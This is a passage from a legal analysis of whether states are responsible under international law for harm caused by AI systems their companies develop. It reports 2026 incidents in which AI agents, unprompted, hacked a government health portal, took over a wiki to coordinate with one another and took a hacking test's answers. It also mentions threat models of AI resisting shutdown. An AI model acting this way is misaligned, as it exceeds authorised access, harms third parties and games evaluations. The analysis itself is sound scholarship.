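It is less convincing as a basis for duties to assess and license software before it causes harm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of cyber law by international experts, accepts a binding duty of due diligence but limits it to operations with serious adverse consequences. It also rejects a general duty to take preventive measures against attacks that have not yet begun. Even if the American government lost the cyber argument, its duty might therefore be much narrower than the one in the climate opinion. It would have to stop a rogue AI system that it knew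 was attacking other countries, but perhaps not examine the system before training.

One argument for the wider duty doesn't depend on the cyber debate. In *Duties Owed*, a 2017 Yale Law Journal article, Walton traces the duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm to roots broader than environmental law. States have also pursued claims over falling space objects and misfired weapons. She argues that harm can be intangible and that the link between an activity and the damage need not be physical, which would avoid the main difficulty with the 2001 articles. But she was writing about state-sponsored cyberattacks. She also argues that liability can follow from harm alone, without any breach of the law, which she acknowledges is controversial.

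Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies due diligence directly to AI, saying that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory, whether the danger is malfunction or misuse. The word "arguably" is fair, because no international court has decided whether the duty covers AI, and the country with the most frontier developers doesn't accept the premise.

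### The break-ins of 2026

Until 2026, anyone applying these rules to runaway AI had to use hypothetical cases. That year, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into real websites without being told to.

In May and June, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and apparently used them to coordinate with one another. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes the result as a bulletin board for AI agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nobody noticed until late August.

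The Australian break-in happened on 19 June, local time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server, read parts of some program files, created a small test file and retrieved unpublished data.

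In July OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and took the answers to a test of hacking ability. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*). OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had breached several other services.

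Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so that break-in mostly involved two American companies. The duty to prevent harm to other states doesn't apply unless the break-in harmed users or servers abroad. The German and Australian incidents crossed a border, and a claim over either would depend on what the United States knew, what it should have done and how much harm resulted.

There is no public evidence that any American official knew about the wiki or the Medicare portal while the agents were using them. OpenAI itself had documented the Australian breach only by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. A claim that the United States knowingly allowed the June break-ins would therefore probably fail. The government learned more in July, when the FBI heard from Hugging Face and OpenAI's role became public. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia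 incident* (Hashim, 2026) cites findings by the research group Transluce that OpenAI agents had tried to hack websites from 6 March until at least 16 September. A claimant would concentrate on the last two months of that period, when the government could no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

A careful state would at least have made companies report such break-ins quickly, so that it could warn the countries affected. The 2001 articles require a state to notify others of an emergency without delay, and Albania lost the Corfu Channel case largely because it gave no warning. OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the Australian breach before telling anyone in Australia. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff found the message a day and a half later. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, apparently without mentioning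 the breach.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company's conduct is not in itself a breach by the United States, so the question is whether US law should have required OpenAI to disclose the incident sooner. SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents apply mainly when someone has died or been injured, or when a catastrophic risk has materialised, so they probably did not cover the theft of a set of statistics. This gap is the best evidence that American regulation fell short. Hashim reports that Google also stayed silent after discovering in July that its models had hacked other companies, until the *Wall Street Journal* disclosed it in September.

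To count as significant under the commission's commentary, harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Marles told reporters that the impact of the breach was "relatively minor" because the agent had seen only aggregated statistics, not patient records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, call the scope significant because most Australians deal with the agency. But the number of people who depend on a system indicates the potential harm, not the actual harm. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea, destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers, and Walton still classes it as "low-intensity". Filling a wiki with strange edits and copying a set of health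 statistics did far less harm.

The climate opinion accepts that many small contributions can combine to cause significant harm, but it concerns greenhouse gases, which all end up in the same atmosphere. A lawyer for Australia would have difficulty using it to add the incidents together, because break-ins at a wiki in Germany and a portal in Australia do not combine to do serious damage to either country.

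So the United States probably didn't breach the duty in these incidents, but they would weaken its defence if a similar one happened. Just Security points out that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while AI agents may act unpredictably. Unpredictability was a strong defence before 2026. A government may still be unable to predict which website an agent will attack, but it now knows that agents under test can attack websites, including in other countries, and that their developers may not notice for weeks.

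### Breaches of sovereignty that nobody intended

Australia might also complain that the agent violated its sovereignty. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or interfering with its governmental functions. This rule could matter even when the damage is slight, though Britain denies that it exists in customary international law for cyber operations.

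Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) considers an AI intrusion that nobody wanted. She notes that incidents so far have involved companies, or companies and governments, but thinks similar ones may soon arise between states. In her example, a government uses an AI model to defend itself against external threats, and the model carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. This raises the question of whether breaching the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent, knowledge or neither.

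The general rules of state responsibility don't require intent unless the particular obligation does. A military pilot who crosses a border because of a faulty compass has still entered foreign airspace without permission. If sovereignty works the same way in cyberspace, the government in van Benthem's example has broken the law even though its officials were asleep. A rule without any mental element would be harsh on states that use AI carefully, but requiring one would let a government escape responsibility by deploying a system it doesn't understand.

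Neither reading gives Australia a claim over the Medicare portal, because the obligation to respect sovereignty binds states and the agent belonged to OpenAI. Australia would have to attribute the company's conduct to the United States, which is a separate and difficult step, or rely on the duty of prevention. That duty depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, not on whether anyone intended it.

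### The two governments behind the training run

In variant B, 10,000 deaths in several countries are significant harm by any definition, so the dispute would be about whether the United States took enough care. The victims' governments would argue that it let a company risk a catastrophe without requiring a permit or an independent assessment, and without notifying anyone abroad. American lawyers would reply that no international standard requires more than SB 53 does, and that due diligence in cyberspace is voluntary anyway. If a court accepted that the duty covers AI at all, the lack of an assessment would be hard to defend, because the United States has the money and experts to carry one out and the possible harm is extremely severe.

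The state that hosts the data centre has the same duty, because part of the activity takes place on its territory. It may know only that a foreign company is renting a very large number of chips. Under the 2001 articles, it should find out what the chips are for before it authorises the work, but a court would probably expect less of a small country with no AI specialists. The state could stop the part of the run on its territory simply by cutting off the electricity, but the company might then move the work elsewhere.

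Variant A is harder for a claimant because the duty to assess risks in advance is firmly established only for the environment. The claimant state would have to persuade a court to extend that duty to software that has harmed no one. The chief executives' warnings, which prompted Koh and Walton to call for regulation, would help show that the danger was foreseeable.

Under the 2001 articles, a state with reasonable grounds to fear significant harm from an activity abroad can already ask for notification and the technical details, without waiting for a new treaty. If the other state refuses, it has to give documented reasons and, if asked, enter consultations. During those talks it should also suspend the activity for a reasonable period where appropriate. The United States could ignore such a request, since the articles are not a treaty. But a leaked copy of the executive's memo would give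 almost any country reasonable grounds to make one, and a refusal would leave a written record that the United States had been warned.

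## Does the precautionary principle oblige states to act before the danger is proven?

If a government rejects a foreign complaint about a dangerous training run as premature because experts disagree about whether the danger is real, the complainant could invoke the precautionary principle. The principle took shape in the 1980s, when governments realised that environmental damage could become irreversible while they waited for proof. Whether it helps with AI depends on which version is law and how far it applies outside environmental protection.

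### Three versions of the principle

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference. Under it, states are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities" to protect the environment. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they are not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

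Read literally, Principle 15 only bars states from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The American government could still let the invented company's training run go ahead because it wants economic growth or fears falling behind China. Neither reason is about scientific uncertainty, so the government would be complying with the principle's wording.

The same idea can protect a government that wants to act. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled against a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, but it accepted that a responsible government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. A country that banned risky AI models could use this reasoning if the United States challenged the ban under trade law.

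A stronger version of the principle treats uncertainty as a reason to act. In Arie Trouwborst's formulation, which Druzin and colleagues quote, states must take effective and proportionate action once there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible harm, even if its cause, extent or probability is uncertain.

The most demanding version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates the risk. Under the World Charter for Nature, a non-binding UN resolution of 1982, activities should not proceed if nobody fully understands their potential harm. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the ICJ argued for such a shift in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, because the state that creates a danger often holds most of the information about it. That is also true of frontier AI developers. But the ICJ held in the Uruguayan pulp mill case that a precautionary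 approach does not reverse the burden of proof. Reversing it for AI would probably amount to a ban, since no developer knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe.

| Version | What it requires of a government | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse | Not to cite scientific doubt as a reason for delay | Widely accepted for the environment; binding where a treaty includes it |
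| Uncertainty requires action | To take proportionate measures against a plausible serious risk | Part of due diligence in environmental law; disputed as a general rule |
| The burden of proof shifts | To stop the activity until somebody shows that it is safe | Found in a few special regimes; the ICJ declined to apply it in 2010 |

### What the courts have decided

The first major ruling on precaution as a duty concerned deep-sea mining. Mining companies need a state to sponsor them before they can work on the international seabed, and in 2010 the authority that regulates the industry asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what obligations those states had. According to ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the authority's regulations had made Rio's non-binding statement on precaution binding.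 The chamber added that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's due diligence even where those regulations do not apply. A state fails in this duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient.

The chamber was more careful about whether the precautionary approach was customary law, observing that its inclusion in a growing number of treaties had "initiated a trend" in that direction.

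The ICJ did not complete that trend in its 2025 climate opinion. The court lists the duties to prevent environmental harm and to cooperate as customary law. It lists precaution separately, among principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, and holds that these principles are not standalone obligations within the climate treaties. But the court also endorsed the chamber's statement about plausible indications of risk, so a state that already has a duty to prevent environmental harm cannot meet it by waiting for certainty.

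In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, Foster praises the court for embracing the principle with "thoroughness and care". In a companion paper, *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster also wonders whether the court was hinting at a reversed burden of proof. The court had suggested that a country that stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate with their members has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law. This suggestion would be of little use against the United States in an AI case, because it depends on a treaty regime that nearly every country has joined, and AI has no comparable regime.

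Both rulings are advisory opinions, which the Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries’ Climate Obligations* notes can serve as evidence of the law. Some other evidence weighs against treating precaution as customary law. In the beef dispute, the United States denied that it was customary law and called it an "approach" rather than a principle, while Canada thought it was not yet part of international law. The WTO's appeals body left the question open, but added that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops noted that no international court had yet recognised precaution as general or customary law.

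### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

The argument of Druzin and colleagues that states must already regulate the risk of human extinction from AI has five steps.

1. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival, but nobody can rule it out.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers grave threats to humanity as well as damage to the environment.
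3. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from dangers that private companies create.
4. This duty extends to uncertain dangers, because human rights bodies have built precaution into it.
5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate the companies responsible.

The first step is hard to dispute, although critics deny that a possibility of this kind is enough to trigger any legal duty.

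Druzin and his co-authors argue that precaution is a general principle, relying largely on the many treaties that include it, on subjects such as the ozone layer, biodiversity and toxic chemicals. But those treaties may also show that states accept precaution only where they have agreed to it. The ICJ's description of precaution as a guiding principle supports their argument only partly, because a guide to interpreting other rules does not create a duty to regulate AI unless one of those rules already covers AI.

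The other claim, that precaution extends beyond the environment, is the weakest part of the argument. It rests partly on the reasoning that waiting for proof is dangerous whenever the damage would be irreversible, whether it comes from a chemical or a computer. It also rests on the Rio Declaration, which puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, and on its 1972 predecessor, the Stockholm Declaration, which covers the man-made environment as well as the natural one. States have since applied precaution to food safety and biotechnology.

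This argument is a persuasive reason to change the law. But Principle 15 opens by stating its purpose as protecting the environment, and the seabed chamber noted that the principle's second sentence covers only measures against "environmental degradation". Even Trouwborst, whose strong version of the duty would help the argument, thinks the principle applies only to the environment in general international law. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge this in a footnote.

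Another problem with the food and biotechnology examples is that they mostly allow states to be cautious without requiring it. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a country "may provisionally adopt" protective measures when the evidence is insufficient. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, scientific uncertainty does not prevent a country from refusing imports. Neither agreement obliges a country to restrict a risky product. EU courts do require authorities to take appropriate measures against potential health risks, but EU law binds only the EU and its members. Outside environmental law, then, there is good evidence that states are allowed to act before a danger is proven, but much less evidence that they are obliged to.

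If the feared catastrophe included severe damage to nature, such as the effects of a nuclear war, this difficulty would largely disappear.

### The right to life

The third step has stronger legal support. More than 170 states, including the United States, have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 6 protects the right to life. It bans arbitrary killing and requires governments to protect people from threats to life that others create, including industrial accidents and disease. Human rights treaties bind states, so the ban does not directly bind a private AI company.

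The United States has long maintained that the covenant protects only people who are within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. That reading would exclude about 96% of the people endangered by the hypothetical training run. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted that a state can be responsible for serious harm abroad caused by activities on its territory. The disagreement matters less here than for a polluted river, because a system that might kill most people also threatens Americans. The United States could therefore owe a duty to regulate it even on its own narrow reading.

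For the fourth step, the main authority is General Comment 36, published in 2019 by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant. It requires states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The comment also endorses a precautionary approach, but in a passage about the environment, climate change and unsustainable development. The committee's general comments are influential interpretations, but they do not bind states. The United States (2024) told the ICJ that the covenant does not oblige its parties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases. The ICJ nevertheless counted human rights law among the most directly relevant law on climate change.

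The cases are less helpful than the general comment. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered a threat from rising seas that lay 10 to 15 years in the future, which shows that the danger need not be immediate. But the majority found that Australia had violated only other rights of the islanders, not their right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has found violations over dangerous activities, including a rubbish tip in Istanbul where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993. The authorities there had failed to deal with a well-understood danger, which experts had warned them about two years earlier.

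*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) is closer to the AI case. A gold mine used cyanide near the applicants' home, and the family could not prove that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. The court still ruled against Romania, partly on precautionary grounds, because the authorities had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public. But the ruling relied on the right to private and family life, and the mine had already had a major spill. In 1997, people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power station lost a case about their access to a court because the judges found that they had not shown a serious, specific and imminent danger.

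The right to life may provide a better argument than precaution as a general principle. General Comment 36 already covers reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of this one. If a court accepted that a disputed 5% chance of mass death is foreseeable, the right to life could by itself support a duty to regulate, without anyone having to prove that Principle 15 applies to software. The court would still be extending existing human rights law, but that would be a much smaller step.

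In the last step, Druzin and colleagues draw on the European cases, which require states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities but leave governments considerable freedom in how they do so. Druzin and colleagues do not propose specific rules for AI, and their argument supports independent inspection better than it supports a complete halt.

### When waiting is also dangerous

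The American law professor Cass Sunstein made the most influential criticism of the principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that a strong precautionary principle threatens to paralyse because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". The principle seems to forbid building the hypothetical AI system because it might kill most people. It also seems to forbid delay, because people the system would have cured could die and a less careful rival might finish first.

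The objection is strongest against a rule that bans any activity with a possible catastrophic outcome. It is weak against a duty to assess, because a few months of independent testing would usually be a small burden compared with either danger. It does not affect the version of the principle that only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse, because that version does not tell them what to do.

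Even then, a government need not be paralysed, because it can compare the risks on both sides. Suppose, very generously, that the system would prevent half of the world's 60 million deaths a year. During a one-year delay, 30 million people would die whom the system would have saved. With a catastrophe that would kill four billion people, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points (30 million ÷ 4 billion), for example from 5% to 4%. These numbers are rough guesses, used here to illustrate the comparison.

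Sunstein himself makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, and Druzin and colleagues use it against critics of AI regulation who cite his work. If these critics treat the executive's 5% as a real probability, the expected deaths are enormous. If they call it meaningless because nobody can know the odds, the case fits Sunstein's exception. Their stronger argument is that slowing AI down carries a catastrophic risk of its own, perhaps because only advanced AI could stop an engineered pandemic. The exception gives no clear answer when both choices could end in disaster. It is also advice to policymakers, and no court has adopted it as a rule of international law.

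### Cost and speculation

Principle 15 covers only "cost-effective" measures. John McGinnis, a critic of AI regulation, argues that AI's large and certain benefits outweigh a remote risk of extinction. Druzin and colleagues reply that this is a cost-benefit test, which weighs whether a given level of safety is worth paying for, while a measure is cost-effective if it achieves that level at the lowest cost.

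They are right about the term, but the cost-effectiveness clause still limits what a government has to do. A measure that doesn't reduce the risk is not cost-effective at any price. If an American ban only moved the training run to a country with weaker rules, it could be expensive and achieve nothing. Requiring an independent assessment is easier to defend, since it would be cheap compared with the training run and would give other governments evidence they could use.

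A more basic objection is that the danger is too speculative to trigger the principle. Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, complained that an earlier California AI bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". In the climate proceedings, the United States argued that theoretical scientific writings do not give a state the knowledge that triggers its duty to prevent harm.

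Courts need some way to reject claims about invented disasters, because otherwise anyone could stop any project by imagining a terrible enough result. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create black holes and destroy the earth. The judges held that even a harm of that size did not excuse her from explaining coherently how the experiment could cause it.

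The case for AI risk is much stronger than the case against the collider. The physicists who ran the collider had studied the black-hole scenario and concluded that the collider was safe, whereas several heads of AI companies are among those warning about AI. AI risk also has a recognisable mechanism, in which a system with harmful goals gains access to computers and resists attempts to stop it. The break-ins of 2026 are "plausible indications" that developers can lose control, which would be enough to require a closer look under the seabed chamber's test. They do not show that an AI system could kill billions of people, and they are weaker grounds for requiring a government to stop all frontier training.

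### What a breach would look like before anyone dies

In variant A, the clearest breach would be a refusal to test the system. Suppose American officials know of the companies' warnings and have the experts to run the tests, but decline because scientists disagree about the danger. If the precautionary duty covers AI, this would breach it even if nobody died, because the officials would have disregarded a plausible risk and used scientific disagreement as an excuse, which Principle 15 does not allow.

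The government would cite SB 53 and argue that it may choose its own methods, but a government that makes a company publish its own assessment has not checked that assessment. A government that had commissioned competent independent tests and acted on the results before allowing the run would be in a far better position, even if the system later caused a disaster.

A court would probably order the United States and the country that hosts the data centre to share information before it ordered either to stop the run. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to halt a new British nuclear fuel plant beside the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused but held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and find ways to deal with them.

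None of this would make the chief executive personally liable. Principle 15 sets out what states should do, and the right to life under the covenant binds governments. Under the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid harming people's rights, but these principles are not binding. Druzin and colleagues think developers who proceed despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility, and that states would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible for a deadly AI attack. Prosecutors would still need to charge those people with an existing crime.

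A government could make precaution binding on a company by writing it into a licence or a contract. ITLOS cites a standard clause in some deep-sea mining exploration contracts that requires the mining company itself to apply a precautionary approach, and the sponsoring state must make sure that it does. The country with the data centre could put a similar clause in its agreement with the AI company and cut off the power if the company broke it.

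## When is a state responsible for what its AI companies do, and what would it owe?

In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The militants were private individuals, but in 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible on two grounds. Iran first broke its own duty to protect the embassy. Later, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue and other Iranian authorities endorsed it, which turned the militants' acts into acts of the Iranian state. A country harmed by an American AI company could try either argument against the United States.

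The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set out the general rules. They cover every kind of breach and are separate from the commission's articles on hazardous activities, which it adopted the same year. They are not a treaty, but the ICJ treats many of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). This applies even if the conduct was legal under domestic law, so the United States could not defend itself by showing that the company had complied with SB 53.

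### When a company's acts count as the state's

International law does not normally treat the conduct of a private company as the conduct of a state. Four exceptions could matter for AI.

| Rule | When the state answers for the conduct | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| State organs (Article 4) | A part of the national or regional government acts | A government laboratory trains the model |
| Delegated power (Article 5) | The law gives a company governmental authority, and the company is using it | A company's system decides which prisoners to hold |
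| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | A company in fact acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | The government orders a training run and directs it |
| Adoption (Article 11) | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | The government takes over an unauthorised hacking operation and continues it |

None of these fits the invented company, which decided for itself to train a commercial model. Government subsidies or cheap electricity would not change that. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but it refused to attribute all their abuses to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In the Tadić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a looser test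 of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use it for state responsibility.

Even if the state nationalised the company, it might not be responsible for the company's conduct, because international law usually treats a company as separate from its owner. A claimant would have to show that the government had used its ownership to bring about this training run, or that the company was exercising public powers. Praise from politicians counts for even less, because a president who called the model a national triumph would be approving of the company's work without adopting it as an act of the United States.

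### Military contracts

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such a contract doesn't make everything the company does an act of the state, so a claimant would have to look at the particular task.

*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* argues that Article 5 makes states responsible for private military contractors whenever they perform functions inherent and exclusive to governments. On that view, the United States would be responsible for the conduct of a company it hired to choose bombing targets. The argument is attractive because it would stop governments from outsourcing violence and then denying responsibility for it. But Article 5 requires the state's law to have given the company governmental authority, and an ordinary supply contract may not do that. The argument also wouldn't cover the training of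 a general-purpose model that the company sells to both hospitals and the army.

If the Pentagon commissioned the training run and directed how the company carried it out, Article 8 would probably apply. The government could still argue that it had ordered a useful model and that the disaster went far beyond its instructions. That defence is weaker when the armed forces operate the system themselves. An AI agent isn't an organ of the state, but the officers who deploy it belong to one, and a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders.

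Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that states should answer for every reasonably foreseeable effect of the AI systems they use in cyber operations, whatever they intended. One precedent is Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly aimed at particular industrial equipment but spread much further. Under this demanding standard, a military that deployed AI agents after the break-ins of 2026 could hardly call unauthorised hacking unforeseeable. The standard would not help a claimant who complains that a government failed to control a private developer, because it covers only AI systems that states themselves use.

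### The government's own failure

The argument about Iran's failure to protect the embassy fits that complaint better. In the climate proceedings, some governments told the ICJ that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases emitted by private companies. The court answered that the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise", because the wrongful act is the government's own failure to regulate them with due diligence. The court added in its opinion that granting licences for fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may also be wrongful.

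A claimant against the United States would not have to show that the government controlled the company, because legislatures and regulators are organs of the state and their inaction counts as the state's own. Article 4 also covers regional governments, so the federal government could not avoid responsibility by blaming California for passing a weak law. The country hosting the data centre would be separately responsible for failing to ask what the chips were for.

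But this argument would fail if a court decided that the duty to prevent harm to other states does not extend to software, because the United States would then have breached no duty.

The articles also provide excuses, two of which a government might invoke after an AI disaster. Force majeure covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. An AI system that has escaped control may well be irresistible, but the government was obliged to take care before it escaped, when that was still possible. A state also cannot use this excuse if it helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk.

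In law, the argument about rivals would be a plea of necessity. American lawyers would have to show that letting the company go ahead was the only way to protect an essential American interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and that doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of the international community. A 5% chance of killing most people impairs such an interest. A state that contributed to the emergency also cannot plead necessity, which would rule out a government that had encouraged the race.

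### Can a state be in breach before anything goes wrong?

Variant A is difficult for a claimant because, under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. In 2007, the ICJ likewise held that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

Jutta Brunnée, the dean of law at the University of Toronto, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that the court has now settled the matter differently for environmental harm, where a state that fails to take precautions can breach its duty of prevention even if no damage follows. Earlier judgments had seemed to require damage. In the climate opinion, the judges held that the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. They also stated that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable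 to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". On this reading, a claimant needs to prove harm only to obtain compensation.

Brunnée is probably right, because the duty is one of care, and a government that takes no care breaks it even if no harm results. But elsewhere in the opinion, which isn't entirely consistent, the court describes the wrongful conduct as "actions or omissions causing significant harm". The General Assembly had also asked only about states that had already caused such harm. The United States would rely on both points and add that a ruling about the climate doesn't automatically apply to AI.

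### Variant A: an order to stop

According to the climate opinion, the duty to end a continuing breach applies whether or not harm has occurred, and it may require a state to revoke laws or administrative decisions. The state may also have to promise not to repeat the breach.

An order in variant A would be directed at the United States, not the company, for failing to regulate. It might affect the training run less than the claimant hoped. The climate judges gave the example of a court ordering a country with an inadequate emissions plan to adopt an adequate one. By analogy, the United States would have to assess the system properly and act on the results. It could suspend training during the tests and, if the results were good enough, lawfully let the company resume. It would have to ban the run permanently only if no careful government could allow it.

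A court might not go even that far. In the pulp mill case, the ICJ treated its finding of a breach as sufficient redress and ordered nothing more. The claimant in variant A could reply that the mill was already built, whereas an assessment of the AI system could still prevent the harm. That reply would be much weaker if training finished before the judgment, although the company would still have to decide whether to release the system.

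### Variant B: paying for 10,000 deaths

Once people have died, a responsible state owes full reparation, which means undoing the consequences of the wrongful act as far as possible. Death cannot be undone, so the main remedy is compensation. The court can also require an apology or other acknowledgement, which lawyers call satisfaction.

The claimant must prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. In the climate proceedings, some states argued that such proof was impossible because so many countries had contributed to the damage, while others wanted the court to presume causation. The court rejected both positions and said causation must be decided on the facts of each case.

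Harm from AI can be easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change, which results from the emissions of nearly every country over many decades. In variant B, one company's system killed the victims. It is harder to link the deaths to what the government failed to do. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no money, because Bosnia had not shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had met its obligations.

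Bosnia's problem could easily recur. Suppose the United States should have required independent tests before training continued, but did not. The victims' countries have a good claim if the tests would have revealed the malfunction, but if no test available at the time could have found it, the government's carelessness made no difference. The worse the science of testing AI systems, the more easily a careless government can argue that testing would not have helped. A claimant might do better to argue that a careful government would have refused permission because nobody could test the system adequately.

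The victims' countries could claim against either the United States or the country with the data centre, without having to sue both. In the climate opinion, the ICJ accepted that the rules can deal with several injured states and several responsible ones, and that a court can divide responsibility among the responsible states. The ICJ could point to data on each country's share of emissions, but no such data exist for AI, so a court would probably compare what each government knew and could have done.

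The best guide to the amount is the ICJ's 2022 judgment on Uganda's war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court estimated that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths, close to the toll in variant B. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. Because the evidence was poor, the judges awarded lump sums totalling $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people. That is at most $22,500 per death ($225 million ÷ 10,000), and the $225 million also covered injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers and the displacement of civilians.

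Countries with better records and higher incomes could expect larger awards. But American regulators value a statistical life at over $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At that rate, 10,000 lives would be worth more than $100 billion. An award on the scale of the Uganda judgment would be a small fraction of that, and would give a rich government little financial reason to regulate.

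### Paying without having done wrong

Everything so far depends on a breach, so a careful state would owe nothing even in variant B. The International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary that states must sometimes compensate people for lawful conduct, such as taking property for a public purpose, but that such a duty requires a separate rule. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault. Walton thinks general international law may already impose it for some transboundary harm, but the clear examples come from treaties.

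The strongest rule on state liability covers spaceflight. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object, arranges its launch or provides the territory for it is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, a claimant must prove fault. The convention does not cap compensation, and it makes states liable for private launches too. If a SpaceX rocket launched from Texas fell on a village in Mexico, the United States would owe compensation however careful everyone had been. No equivalent rule would apply if the company's AI system caused the same damage from a data centre in Texas.

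The convention has produced one well-known claim. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million, of which Canada claimed just over C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada waited three years and recovered about a fifth of its costs, even though the convention did not require it to prove fault.

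The nuclear treaties make a reactor's operator liable instead of the state. Victims don't have to prove fault, and they bring all their claims against the operator, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. In return, the operator's liability can be capped. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and its Brussels supplement, the operator must carry insurance and now covers at least the first €700 million. The operator's state then provides €500 million, and the member states together provide another €300 million. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each country set its own limit above a minimum.

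These sums are small compared with the cost of a major accident. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than thirty times the three Paris and Brussels tiers combined. Victims whom the treaties don't cover can fare even worse. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and no country brought a claim against it, although fallout had damaged farming across Europe.

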